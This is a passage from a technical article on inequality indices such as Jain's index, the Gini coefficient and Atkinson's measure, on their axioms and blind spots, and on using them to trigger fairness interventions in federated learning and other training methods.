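The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both must equal a constant, which we can call −ε. The solutions are u = x^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) and, when ε = 1, u = ln x. The equally distributed equivalent E must satisfy n · u(E) = Σu(x), which gives the formula from the previous section, E = [(1/n) · Σx^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε)). Rearranging A = 1 − E/μ then gives

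E = μ · (1 − A)

The economist Amartya Sen used the same form with the Gini coefficient, W = μ · (1 − G). If two accuracies are drawn at random, the lower one is W on average. The lower of two numbers is their midpoint minus half the gap between them. The midpoint averages μ and the gap averages 2μG, so the lower accuracy averages μ − μG. For the five groups in the running example, W is 0.82 × (1 − 0.078) = 0.756.

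Both measures rise when one group's accuracy improves and the others stay the same, though for E with ε of 1 or more this requires every accuracy to be above zero. Levelling down therefore lowers both measures. If accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.6, E at ε = 1 falls from 0.735 to 0.600 and Sen's measure falls from 0.675 to 0.600. Multiplying the mean by Jain's index gives a similar-looking measure, but it can fall when a group improves. If four groups have an accuracy of 0.3 and a fifth has 0.9, raising the fifth to 1.0 lowers the product from 0.317 to 0.313.

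Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives a reason to prefer Atkinson's form to Sen's. The axioms in this theory apply to welfare rather than inequality:

- Raising an outcome raises welfare.
- The order of the groups does not matter, and small changes cause no jumps.
- A group whose outcome is the same under two models does not affect which model ranks higher.
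- Multiplying every outcome by a number multiplies welfare by that number.
- If every outcome is 1, welfare is 1.

Only the power means satisfy all of these:

M_p = [(1/n) · Σx^p]^(1/p)

The power mean M_p becomes the geometric mean at p = 0, and the transfer principle requires p to be 1 or less. Setting p = 1 − ε makes M_p equal to Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, E, which is the mean times (1 − Atkinson). Anyone who accepts the axioms is therefore committed to this measure and only has to choose ε.

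Sen's measure fails the axiom about unaffected groups. Suppose two groups have accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9 under one model and 0.6 and 0.7 under another, while a third group has the same accuracy under both. If the third group's accuracy is 0.95, Sen's measure ranks the first model higher, by 0.683 to 0.672. If it is 0.4, the measure ranks the second model higher, by 0.500 to 0.489. People who care about how groups stand relative to each other could accept this reversal. But for a developer choosing between the two models, the accuracy of a group that does equally well under both seems a poor basis for the decision.

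Cousins also argues for optimizing a power mean directly instead of maximizing average accuracy under a fixed limit on an inequality index. With a limit, a tiny measurement error can determine which model is chosen. If one model is barely within the limit and a much more accurate one is barely outside it, developers may need an enormous amount of data to tell which one meets the limit.

Cousins aggregates losses, which training minimizes, using power means with p of 1 or more, which emphasize the worst-served groups, and calls the result *malfare*. Minimizing malfare is generally not the same as maximizing welfare computed on accuracies. Cousins tested this on census data, raising p from 1 to 32 for a linear classifier that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Training losses generally fell for the racial groups with high losses and rose for white and Asian people. Results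 on new data also tended to improve for the high-loss groups, but the model overfitted to small groups, such as Native Americans, who made up 0.96% of the data.

### Are the axioms reasonable for accuracy?

Anonymity is reasonable if the entries in the list are comparable. A list with one accuracy per group gives a group of fifty users the same weight as a group of five million. Speicher and colleagues avoid this by counting people instead of groups. In their example, one group makes up 70% of the people and another 30%, and a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 for one group and 0.6 for the other. Between-group inequality is 0.06 if the larger group has the higher rate and 0.04 if the smaller one does, although the difference in rates is 0.2 in both cases.

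Replication invariance helps when comparing models tested on different numbers of groups, but it applies only when the whole set of groups is copied exactly. If a developer splits groups more finely, the between-group part of a decomposable index can rise but cannot fall, so results for four groups and for forty are not comparable. Continuity is easy to accept because measured accuracies vary a little from one validation set to the next. Decomposability is useful for finding where inequality lies, but it seems more a convenience than a requirement of fairness, and the Gini coefficient's failure to satisfy it is a weak reason to reject that index.

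The transfer principle is more doubtful. It counts any narrowing of a gap as an improvement if the total stays the same, but accuracy may only be useful above some minimum. Suppose doctors can rely on a medical test only if its accuracy is at least 0.95. If retraining changes the accuracies for two groups from 0.97 and 0.50 to 0.94 and 0.53, every index in the table improves, but the test, which was usable for one group, is now usable for neither. The principle does have the advantage that it ranks outcomes the same way whether developers measure accuracy or error, because a point of accuracy gained is a point of error lost.

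Scale invariance makes sense for incomes because the choice between dollars and cents is arbitrary, but accuracy has no arbitrary unit. If accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 both fall by a third, to 0.6 and 0.4, every index stays the same, so an index alone can miss a general decline. The same indices would show a large improvement in equality if computed on the error rates, which rise from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6.

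Speicher and colleagues prove that the two doubtful axioms can together lead to a strange result. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical to a model, and 100 of them would repay. Rejecting everyone is correct for the other 900. Using the benefits from the toy example, the 100 who would repay get 0 and the other 900 get 1. By scale invariance, we can double every benefit without changing inequality, so the 900 now have 2 each. If we then move one unit from each of 90 people with 2 to each of 90 people with 0, inequality falls by the transfer principle. This leaves 10 people with 0, 180 with 1 and 810 with 2.

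A model that approved 90% of applicants at random would produce the same distribution on average, but only 18% of its decisions would be correct. Any index that satisfies anonymity and these two axioms must therefore rate it as more equal than the model that rejects everyone, which is right 90% of the time. This result also depends on counting an undeserved loan as twice the benefit of a correct decision. If a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, Jain's index equals the accuracy, so the model that rejects everyone scores 0.90 and the random model scores 0.18.

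## What do the indices fail to see?

Any formula that reduces a list of accuracies to one number loses information, and its axioms partly determine what is lost. Scale invariance removes information about the overall level of the outcomes, and anonymity removes information about who has which outcome. Other losses depend on the inputs the developer chooses. All of these losses occur before the score is used in training.

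### The level of the outcomes

A yes-or-no classifier with an accuracy of 0.5 for each of five groups does no better than a coin toss for any of them. Yet its Jain's index is a perfect 1, and its Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices are all 0. The running example, with accuracies of 0.9 for four groups and 0.5 for the fifth, has a Jain's index of 0.963. A developer who chose by Jain's index would pick the first classifier, even though it is much less accurate for four groups and no more accurate for the fifth.

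The level does affect the index in one way. The formulas divide by the mean, so a gap of a given size raises the index more when the mean is low. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) had four language models recommend films, jobs and music. They scored each user's recommendations with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close a ranking is to the ideal one. With one of the models, GLM-4-9B, the standard deviation between groups of users was 0.149 for music and 0.093 for jobs. But the Gini coefficient was 0.162 for music and 0.828 for jobs, largely because the average NDCG was 0.462 for music and 0.041 for jobs. A high index can therefore result from wide gaps, or from modest gaps in a model that does badly for nearly everyone.

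A recommender system that showed every film equally often to people who wanted none of them would get a perfect score on an index computed only from how often each item appears. Researchers have tried to account for quality with fairness measures that combine an item's exposure with its relevance to users. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (2024) examined such measures. According to the summary in the thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, several of them always gave near-perfect fairness scores and responded only weakly to changes in exposure or relevance. The study recommends measuring fairness and relevance separately.

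The thesis also describes a way to combine relevance and fairness afterwards. An algorithm starts with the most relevant recommendations that the test data allow and makes them fairer step by step, tracing a curve of the best achievable trade-offs. The developer picks a point on the curve and measures how far each model is from it. For a classifier with a few groups, reporting the mean next to the index is much simpler.

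### Gains that lower the index

Suppose retraining raises a model's accuracies on five groups from (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.52). Every group gains, but Jain's index falls from 0.986 to 0.967.

To see why, let S be the sum of the outcomes and Q the sum of their squares, so that J = S²/(nQ). Differentiating with respect to one outcome xⱼ gives

∂J/∂xⱼ = 2S · (Q − S·xⱼ) / (nQ²)

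Everything outside the brackets is positive, so a small rise in xⱼ increases J only if xⱼ is below Q/S, the sum of squares divided by the sum. In the first model, Q/S is 2.21 / 3.3 = 0.670. The four groups at 0.7 are above this, so any gain for one of them lowers the index. The fifth group's gain of 0.02 raises it, but by too little to offset the effect of the other groups' gains. That group would have needed an accuracy of 0.643 to keep Jain's index unchanged.

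Q/S also equals the mean divided by J. When outcomes are fairly even, J is close to 1, so Q/S is only slightly above the mean and gains for most of the better-served groups lower the model's J.

The other indices have the same property. The Gini coefficient worsens from 0.048 to 0.074 in this case. Any index that is at its best only under perfect equality must get worse when one of several equal groups improves. This matters little when people divide a fixed amount, but it matters more for accuracy, because total accuracy can grow. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent is a more sensible measure here because it takes the mean into account. It improves from 0.654 to 0.806 at an inequality aversion of 1.

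In *How to measure efficiency?*, Legrand and Touati (2007) prove that if an index rises whenever any outcome rises, choosing the option with the highest index always gives a *Pareto-optimal* result, meaning that no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. There is no such guarantee if the index can fall when outcomes rise, as Jain's can. The proof needs only two options, one of which is better for everyone but has a lower index. The two models above are such a pair, since Jain's index favours the one that is worse for all five groups.

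Legrand and Touati add that Jain's index can also conflict with max-min fairness, which makes the lowest outcome as high as possible. Between accuracies of (0.95, 0.60) and (0.59, 0.61) for two groups, max-min fairness favors the first pair because its minimum is higher. Jain's index is higher for the second, at 0.9997 against 0.951, even though moving from the first pair to the second lowers one group's accuracy by 36 percentage points and raises the other's by only one. Developers who want to protect the worst-served group could easily choose Jain's index and end up with a lower minimum accuracy.

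### Accuracy or error

Jain's index for the running example drops from 0.963 to 0.559 if the developer computes it on error rates instead of accuracies. The error rates are 0.1 for four groups and 0.5 for the fifth. The standard deviation is 0.16 in both cases, but the mean is 0.82 for accuracy and 0.18 for error, so the coefficient of variation is 4.6 times as large for error. If the mean accuracy were 0.99, the coefficient would be 99 times as large for error.

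The choice can also reverse the ranking of two models. In this example, a new model is more accurate than the old one for both of its groups:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.98, 0.94 |
| Error rates | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| Jain's index on accuracy | 0.9956 | 0.9996 |
| Jain's index on error | 0.962 | 0.800 |

The new model is more equal when the index is computed on accuracy but far less equal when it is computed on error, because the worse-served group used to get 1.5 times as many errors as the other and now gets three times as many. Both descriptions are correct. If each error does serious harm, as a wrongly refused loan does, the ratio of errors seems closer to what people would complain about. But the index on errors becomes too sensitive when errors are rare. Error rates of 0.001 and 0.003 also give 0.800, and few people would worry about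 that gap.

The developer can avoid this problem by using the absolute gap, which shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04 whichever quantity they choose. The absolute gap is not scale-invariant, but there is little reason to require scale invariance for accuracy.

Engineers typically check whether data transfers on a computer network get equal speeds, but speed may be the wrong quantity to compare. Zapletal and Kuipers (2023) argue in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness* that most users care about when a transfer finishes. In their example, two downloads would each take 30 seconds alone. If they share a link equally, both finish after 60 seconds. If one takes 75% of the capacity, it finishes after 40 seconds, and the other still finishes after 60 because it then has the whole link to itself.

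While the downloads compete, Jain's index on their speeds is 0.8, although nobody waits longer than under equal sharing. Computing the index on completion times only reduces the problem, because the index is 0.96 for waits of 40 and 60 seconds and 1 for two waits of 60. Zapletal and Kuipers prefer to divide each completion time by the shortest one possible and report the mean and maximum of these ratios. In their example, the unequal split lowers the mean from 2 to about 1.67 and leaves the maximum at 2, which matches the intuition that one user gained and no one lost.

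### Inequality hidden inside groups

A developer also has to decide whose outcomes go into the list. Most of the inequality among the COMPAS defendants was within groups, and recommender systems show the same pattern. In an example from the thesis, one group has 11 users and the other has 901. Their average NDCG scores are 0.546 and 0.471, so the Gini coefficient between the groups is only 0.037. For the same recommendations, the Gini coefficient across all 912 individuals is 0.446.

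The thesis presents these groups as handpicked, but the full experiments also showed less inequality between groups than between individuals. With GLM-4-9B recommending films, Rampisela and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.130 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.705 between the 620 users. For music, the figures were 0.162 and 0.462. Some of the inequality between individuals is probably due to chance, since each person's score depends on just ten recommendations and many people score zero.

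Measuring inequality across individuals instead of groups also changed how the setups ranked. Rampisela and colleagues compared eight setups: four language models with two kinds of prompt each. No measure computed on individuals consistently gave the same full ranking as one computed on groups. The choice matters less for finding the most equal setup. Under the Gini coefficient, the same setup ranked first at both levels on all three datasets, and this was also true of the Atkinson index.

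### Scores that cannot reach their limits

In their study of eight measures for recommender systems, Rampisela and colleagues found that none could always reach both ends of its stated range.

The most even way to divide four recommendation slots among three products is 2, 1 and 1, which gives a Jain's index of 0.889 and a Gini coefficient of 0.167. Someone who expected the values for perfect equality, 1 and 0, would look for a bias that isn't there. Similarly, if a shop with 20 products shows the same ten to every customer, the Gini coefficient is only 0.5, even though no other set of ten-product lists could be more unequal.

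Accuracies on small validation sets can have this problem too. If one group has three examples and another has ten, their accuracies can be equal only at 0 or 1.

Rampisela and colleagues rescaled the measures so that the worst achievable result scores 0 and the best scores 1 (or the reverse for the Gini coefficient). This made almost no difference on a music-listening dataset with 2,823 items and 18,590 slots. Jain's index for one recommender, MultiVAE, went from 0.134 to 0.132. The correction matters mainly for short lists, as does the choice between the two versions of the Gini coefficient.

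Rescaling does not make different measures comparable. On the same MultiVAE recommendations, a rescaled measure based on Shannon entropy was 0.763, and 68% of the items appeared at least once. These two figures and the one for Jain's index are all on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means fairer. Yet the system looks very unfair by Jain's index and decent by the other two, so a threshold that suits one measure cannot be reused for another.

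Another measure in the study, which compares each user's recommendations with random ones, gave 0.000970 for all seven recommenders on the music data, including one that recommends the most popular items. With a single round of recommendations, its formula depends only on the number of users, items and positions, so every recommender must get the same score. Since 0 is the best possible score, a reader could mistake this constant for evidence of near-perfect fairness.

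Some measures cannot be computed in common situations. The original entropy measure was undefined for every recommender on all six datasets, because each system left some items out and the formula takes the logarithm of zero. Theil's index can fail in the same way if a program evaluates x · ln x directly at x = 0 instead of using its limit, 0. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient are undefined only when every outcome is zero, since they divide by the total. A model in early training could easily produce this case by failing every problem in a hard set for every group, so any switching rule based on these indices needs an instruction for it.

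### Which group loses

Jain's index does not depend on which group has which accuracy, a property called anonymity. If an update changes the accuracies of two groups from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9), the index stays at 0.925, although the first group has lost 40 percentage points.

The same applies over time. Suppose a developer checks a model for five groups in five successive rounds and each time finds four accuracies of 0.9 and one of 0.5. Jain's index is 0.963 in every round. If each group has the low score once, every group averages 0.82 over the five rounds, and the index of these averages is 1. If the same group has the low score every time, the index of the averages stays at 0.963. Most people would consider a permanent disadvantage much worse than a rotating one, but a developer who logs only the index for each round can't tell which occurred. Logging each group's accuracy in every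 round solves this and takes almost no extra storage.

### Measuring harm instead

Network engineers have cited this weakness as a reason not to use Jain's index to approve new *congestion control algorithms*, which decide how fast a computer sends data when several transfers share a link. Suppose a transfer with an established algorithm and one with a new algorithm share 100 megabits per second. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues point out in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (2019) that the index is 0.61 whether the established algorithm gets 90 and the new one 10, or the other way round. But only people who chose the new algorithm suffer in the first case, while the new algorithm slows down everyone else in the second.

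Ware and colleagues also object that equal speeds are so hard to achieve that designers ignore them as a standard. Some designers have argued that it is acceptable for their algorithms to be unfair to Cubic, the default in Linux, because Cubic isn't even fair to itself. Their other objection is that some important quantities, such as delay, are not resources to divide equally, since everyone wants less of them.

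They propose measuring *harm*. If x is a transfer's performance alone and y is its performance after a competitor arrives, then

harm = (x − y)/x when more is better, and (y − x)/y when less is better

If a video call drops from 15 to 10 megabits per second because a flatmate starts a large download, the harm is 0.33. If its delay grows from 40 to 50 milliseconds, the harm is 0.2. A new algorithm is acceptable if it harms existing traffic no more than existing traffic harms itself.

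Measuring harm requires extra experiments, because engineers must also test the established algorithm against a copy of itself. *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric* (Islam, Hiorth and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this effort was worthwhile, using a physical test network. When Cubic competed with the older algorithm Reno, harm to speed and a simple fairness measure had nearly the same distribution after normalization, so harm added little information. When Google's BBR competed with Cubic, the two measures diverged, because two Cubic transfers share a link less evenly than two Reno transfers do. Islam and colleagues concluded that harm is the more useful guide to whether an algorithm is safe to deploy.

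The result for Cubic and Reno is a weak defence of Jain's index, however, because the tests used a fairness measure that contains information the index lacks. The measure was based on the ratio of the two speeds, and its sign showed which transfer got more.

Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, still reject Jain's index, but they have also found a flaw in their original measure. When a fourth transfer joins three others and all share equally, each of the three loses 25% of its speed. When a third joins two, each loses 33%. Harm is higher in the second case, although the newcomer behaves perfectly in both. They therefore subtract the harm that equal sharing would cause:

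relative harm = harm − (1 − N_old / (N_old + N_new))

where N_old and N_new are the numbers of transfers using each algorithm. In two of their tests, three BBR transfers competed with one Cubic transfer, and Jain's index was 0.8 both times. The relative harm to Cubic was −0.2 in one test and 0.2 in the other. By the formula, Cubic kept about 45% of its solo speed in the first and 5% in the second, when an equal share would have been 25%. Equality is thus back as the reference point, now with a sign to show who is on the losing side. The group at the Internet Engineering Task Force that deals with congestion control has also adopted the underlying principle, and asks whether a new algorithm could do more harm than those in earlier standards.

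The idea applies to model training if x is the previous model's accuracy for each group. When accuracies rise from (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.52), no group is harmed, but every inequality index gets worse. When two groups swap accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, the group that drops to 0.5 suffers a harm of 0.44, but Jain's index does not change.

Harm depends heavily on the baseline. A group with an accuracy of 0.5 before and after an update has a harm of zero, however much the other groups have improved. Ware and colleagues deliberately favour the status quo, which is reasonable when the aim is to protect existing internet users from a newcomer. But if a model has served one group badly from the start, the status quo is the problem, and an inequality index would at least show the disparity.

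## What happens when an index decides when training changes course?

In every round of training, a switching rule built on an inequality index measures each group's outcome on validation data, computes the index, compares it with a threshold and chooses the next update. Because the index is used only to choose between two procedures, an error in its value matters only if it puts the index on the wrong side of the threshold.

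### Level rules and trend rules

A level rule acts on the current value of the index. This one favours weak groups while Jain's index (J) is below a threshold c:

```
for each round:
    x = each group's accuracy on validation data
    if every entry of x is 0:
        keep the previous weights
    else:
        J = (sum of x)^2 / (n * sum of x^2)
        if J < c:  give groups with low accuracy more weight
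        else:      use the usual weights
    train for one round with these weights
```

A trend rule acts on the recent change in the index. This one averages the Gini coefficient over two successive windows of D rounds each, and favours weak groups once the coefficient has nearly stopped falling:

```
for each round t:
    x = each group's accuracy on validation data
    G[t] = Gini coefficient of x
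    if t < 2D:
        use the usual weights
    else:
        earlier = average of G over the D rounds before the last D
        recent  = average of G over the last D rounds
        if earlier - recent < eta:  give groups with low accuracy more weight
        else:                       use the usual weights
    train for one round with these weights
```

These rules can give opposite results. If inequality is high but falling quickly, the level rule triggers an intervention but the trend rule does not. If inequality has settled at a very low value, only the trend rule triggers one.

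A level rule also ignores how high accuracy is, because the index does. In the earlier example, retraining helped all five groups but lowered J from 0.986 to 0.967, so a rule with c = 0.975 would start intervening. The same rule would stop intervening if the strong groups got worse.

### How FedGA chooses its moment

Liu's method, FedGA, is a trend rule. It is based on the idea that favouring weak clients from the start can make the final model less fair. Earlier research divided federated training into two phases. In the first, the clients' updates resemble each other and the shared model changes a lot. In the second, each client's update moves the model towards that client's own data, and the updates partly cancel out.

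FedGini, a 2023 method that Liu builds on, uses the size of the model's updates, measured as the average squared change in its parameters, to time the start of the later phase. Despite its name, it does not use the Gini coefficient for this. In Liu's account, it compares the average update size over one window of rounds with the average over the same window shifted back one round. The two windows share all but one round each, so the difference depends on only two rounds and is sensitive to noise in either.

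Liu noticed that during ordinary training on artificial data, the Gini coefficient of the clients' accuracies fell at almost the same time as the update size, and used the coefficient as a substitute that is faster to compute. On one image model, the timing calculation took about 0.2 seconds with FedGini and six millionths of a second with FedGA. FedGini's calculation takes longer on larger models, but 0.2 seconds is short compared with the time clients need to train an image model.

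In each round, FedGA computes the coefficient for the participating clients and applies the two-window test. The test uses only the change in the coefficient, so it can trigger an intervention whether the coefficient is 0.02 or 0.5. It also triggers one when the coefficient rises, because the difference between the windows is then negative, and so below any positive threshold. Intervening when inequality grows seems sensible, but the rule doesn't distinguish this case from a plateau.

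The published algorithm repeats the test every round. If the intervention makes the coefficient fall quickly again, the server goes back to ordinary averaging until the next plateau.

The trigger may mostly detect that the model has stopped improving, which the average accuracy would show just as well. The Gini coefficient measures gaps relative to the mean, so if the average gap between clients stays at 0.2 while their mean accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.125. It stops falling when the mean stops rising, even though the gaps never changed.

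### How FedGA changes the weights

Once the trigger fires, the Gini coefficient plays no further part. The server computes new weights from the accuracies a:

sᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) / Σ(1 − aⱼ), and then wᵢ = e^(λsᵢ) / Σe^(λsⱼ)

Here s is a client's share of the total error and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the intervention. At λ = 0 every client has the same weight. Since clients measure their own accuracy, a client could report a false accuracy to increase its weight.

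Suppose four clients have an accuracy of 0.9 and a fifth has 0.5. The fifth client's share of the total error is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556. Its weight is 0.28 at λ = 1, 0.70 at λ = 5 and 0.96 at λ = 10, so at high values of λ the server can train mainly for one client. Liu tried values from 1 to 10 and found that on most datasets inequality fell and then rose as λ increased.

The formula gives accuracies of (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95) the same weights as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5), because it depends only on the ratios between error rates. The trigger uses accuracies instead, and an index can rank models differently on accuracy than on error.

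A developer who involves more clients per round also unintentionally weakens the intervention, unless λ rises in proportion. If there are ten copies of each of the five clients, every share shrinks to a tenth. At λ = 5, a weak client then has only 1.25 times the weight of a strong one, compared with 9.2 times before.

### How much does the trigger add?

Liu compared FedGA with eight other methods, including ordinary averaging, FedGini and several that give more weight to clients with high losses, and ran each experiment five times. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 38.85% with FedGA and 30.64% with ordinary averaging. FedGA lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.028 relative to ordinary averaging, while FedGini and another method, FedFV, each lowered it by 0.023.

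FedGA's more equal model was no less accurate on average in these experiments. On one version of the artificial data it reached 84.00%, compared with 83.50% for FedFV and 80.95% for FedGini. On Office-Caltech-10, a set of photographs of everyday objects from four sources, it reached 68.23% with one of the two image models, compared with 65.59% for FedGini.

These comparisons test the trigger and the weights together. To separate them, Liu also ran the method with reweighting starting in the first round. The table shows the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients. The numbers in brackets label versions of the artificial data.

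| Dataset | Ordinary averaging | Reweighting from round one | Reweighting after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.64% | 34.73% | 38.85% |
| Artificial data (0, 0) | 0.00% | 27.26% | 28.94% |
| Artificial data (0.5, 0.5) | 0.00% | 40.98% | 43.14% |

Waiting for the trigger accounts for about half of the gain on CIFAR-10 but only about 5% on the artificial data. Even on CIFAR-10, the extra 4.12 points from waiting are less than the standard deviation of 5.43 points across the five runs that started immediately. Still, the Gini coefficient was lower with the delay in all six comparisons that Liu reports, so waiting probably helps somewhat.

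The Gini coefficient sometimes fell without helping the worst-served client. On the Office photographs with the same image model, waiting lowered the coefficient from 0.075 to 0.067. The best-served client fell from 77.63% to 75.25%, and two others rose by 1.8 and 4.4 points. The worst-served client barely changed, going from 58.84% to 58.40%.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the Gini coefficient is a good way to choose when to start reweighting. Both versions use the same weights, but one applies them from the start and the other only after the Gini coefficient triggers the change. A third version that started reweighting at a fixed round, such as round 100, would have shown whether an index is needed to choose the time. Liu gives no values for the window length or the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much tuning the trigger required.

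### A trigger equivalent to Jain's index

No published training method appears to use Jain's index by name to trigger a change in training. Researchers mostly report it as a score. *FedPCD* (2026) reports it for client accuracies because, unlike the standard deviation, it does not grow with the level of accuracy. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) computes it on accuracies and on the benefit each client has accumulated over training, adjusted for how often the client was available. *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (2020) computes it on losses, but selects clients by their estimated losses and how often they have taken part.

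*FEDEBA+* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses Jain's index indirectly. It measures the angle between the vector of clients' losses and the vector (1, 1, …, 1). The angle is zero when all losses are equal, and its squared cosine is Jain's index. When the angle exceeds a limit θ, the server sends out a "fair gradient", an average that gives more weight to clients with high losses, and each client mixes this into its own updates.

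The cosine of the angle is ΣL / (√n · √(ΣL²)), where L denotes the individual losses and n is the number of them. Its square, (ΣL)² / (n · ΣL²), is Jain's index of the losses, J. The method therefore applies a level rule, intervening when J is below cos²θ.

Wang and colleagues varied θ to see how much communication the rule could save. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of whom ten took part in each round, the results were:

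| Limit θ | Same limit as a value of J | Average accuracy | Variance of client accuracy | Extra share of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (always on) | 1 | 72.75% | 68.7 | 50.0% |
| 15° | 0.93 | 71.92% | 76.0 | 26.2% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 70.91% | 71.0 | 12.7% |
| 45° | 0.50 | 70.24% | 79.5 | 0.2% |
| 90° (never on) | 0 | 70.14% | 79.4 | 0% |

Ordinary averaging had an accuracy of 67.79% and a variance of 103.8. About 70% of the reduction in variance therefore came from parts of the method that don't depend on the trigger, such as giving clients with high losses more weight in every round. The trigger reduced the resources needed for the rest, but the best results came from leaving the fair gradient on all the time.

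This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that it pays to wait. The interventions differ, however, and neither study tested the other's timing rule.

The experiments also show that a threshold's effect depends on the quantity it is applied to. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a limit of 15° on the losses kept the intervention on almost constantly. The final accuracies under ordinary averaging had an angle of only 8.7°, or a J of 0.977, so the same limit applied to them would not have triggered the intervention.

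### A controller that learns when to switch

A developer can also let a model learn the switching rule. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained simulated agents that compete for shared resources. Each agent has several sub-policies, which are different ways of behaving, and a controller that picks one every 25 or 50 time steps. One sub-policy collects as much as possible for the agent. The others learn varied behaviour that leaves resources for other agents.

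The controller learns from a reward based on the coefficient of variation (CV):

reward = (ū/c) / (0.1 + |u/ū − 1|)

Here u is the agent's average income so far, ū is the average over all agents, and c is the most an agent can earn in one step. An agent that earns exactly the average gets the highest reward for a given ū. If it earns 20% more or less, the reward falls by two-thirds. Because ū is also in the numerator, the agents gain nothing from becoming equally poor.

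In a scheduling task, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Agents that pursued only their own income used it 96% of the time, but the CV was 1.57 and at least one agent got nothing. With the controller, the agents used it 90% of the time and the CV was 0.17. With the same reward but a single policy instead of a controller, they used it 57% of the time and the CV was 0.22.

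In another task, ten agents grew larger and faster with every target they caught, which gave early winners an advantage. With the controller, they caught 830 targets in total, with individual totals between 79 and 94. With a single policy, they caught 251, with individual totals between 23 and 26. The CV was 0.06 in both cases, so a rule based on CV alone would rate them equally.

After training, the controller tended to choose the selfish sub-policy when its agent was below average and another when it was above, a rule that a developer could have written by hand. The other learned sub-policies mattered less than one might expect. When Jiang and Lu replaced them with random movement in the task with targets, the total was 834 and the CV rose only to 0.08, although the lowest agent's catch fell from 79 to 66. Much of the benefit seems to arise because agents that are ahead stop competing for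 a while.

The method, called FEN, switches how agents act, whereas FedGA switches how a server trains a model. FEN's results are evidence that learning can be easier when a separate controller decides when to switch behaviours. In the task with targets, agents with a controller needed about 300 episodes of training, compared with about 6,000 for agents with a single policy.

### Switching methods with guarantees

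Optimization researchers have studied switching since the 1960s and have proved results about one form of it, the *switching gradient method*. The method minimizes an objective F subject to the constraint that G must not exceed zero. Each step reduces F if the model meets the constraint to within a small tolerance, and reduces G otherwise. Developers therefore don't have to choose the size of a penalty for breaking the constraint.

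The proof relies on F and G being convex, meaning roughly that they are shaped like a bowl. Let w be the model's parameters, w\* the best parameters that meet the constraint, η the step size and L the steepest possible slope. A step that reduces G satisfies

‖new w − w\*‖² ≤ ‖w − w\*‖² − 2η · G(w) + η²L²

The method takes such a step only when G(w) exceeds the tolerance ε. With η = ε/L², the step reduces the squared distance to w\* by at least ε²/L². The same holds for a step on F if F(w) is more than ε above the best value. Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, the method must eventually reach a model that nearly meets the constraint and is nearly optimal.

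Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, study what happens when the server has only a noisy estimate of G. If it uses a fresh estimate in every round, part of the error in the guarantee never disappears, however long training lasts. The size of this part depends on

V = σ²(clients)/m + σ²(examples)/(mB)

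where m is the number of clients that test the constraint, B is the number of examples each one uses, and the σ² terms measure how much results vary between clients and between examples. Larger tests at each client shrink only the second term, because the clients in a round may differ from those left out.

Upadhyay and colleagues reduce the noise by combining estimates from successive rounds. A simple moving average does this, but it lags because older estimates come from older models. Their better method, STORM, has clients test the current and previous models on the same examples, and uses the difference to bring the old average up to date. Halving the error in the guarantee takes about 16 times as many rounds with the moving average and about eight times as many with STORM.

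In a test on breast cancer data, six of 20 clients took part in each round, and each checked the constraint on one example. The model failed to meet the constraint in the available rounds with fresh estimates, but met it with both ways of combining estimates. On census data, where the constraint limited the gap in average predictions between two groups, fresh estimates instead made training too conservative, so the loss stayed higher than necessary.

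A constraint can also apply to every client separately. In *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) minimize the highest client loss while keeping the worst constraint violation within a tolerance. If two clients have similar losses, noise can change which one looks worst from round to round, making the updates swing back and forth. Luo and colleagues instead spread the weight over all clients in proportion to e^(α · loss). With α = 10 and losses of 0.70 and 0.71, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525, so a small measurement error changes them only slightly.

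The guarantees would not carry over to a constraint such as "J must be at least 0.95". Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and two clients have the convex losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². At w = 4 the losses are 9 and 25, and J is 0.82. At w = 10 they are 81 and 121, and J is 0.96. A switching method that starts at w = 4 would try to meet the constraint by increasing w, which moves the model away from the best compromise, w = 0, and makes it worse for both clients.

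### Noise can keep a rule switched on

Group accuracies are estimates too, and their sampling errors tend to inflate an inequality index. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.8 for every group, and the developer tests it on 100 examples from each. The measured accuracies have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the groups look unequal although they are not.

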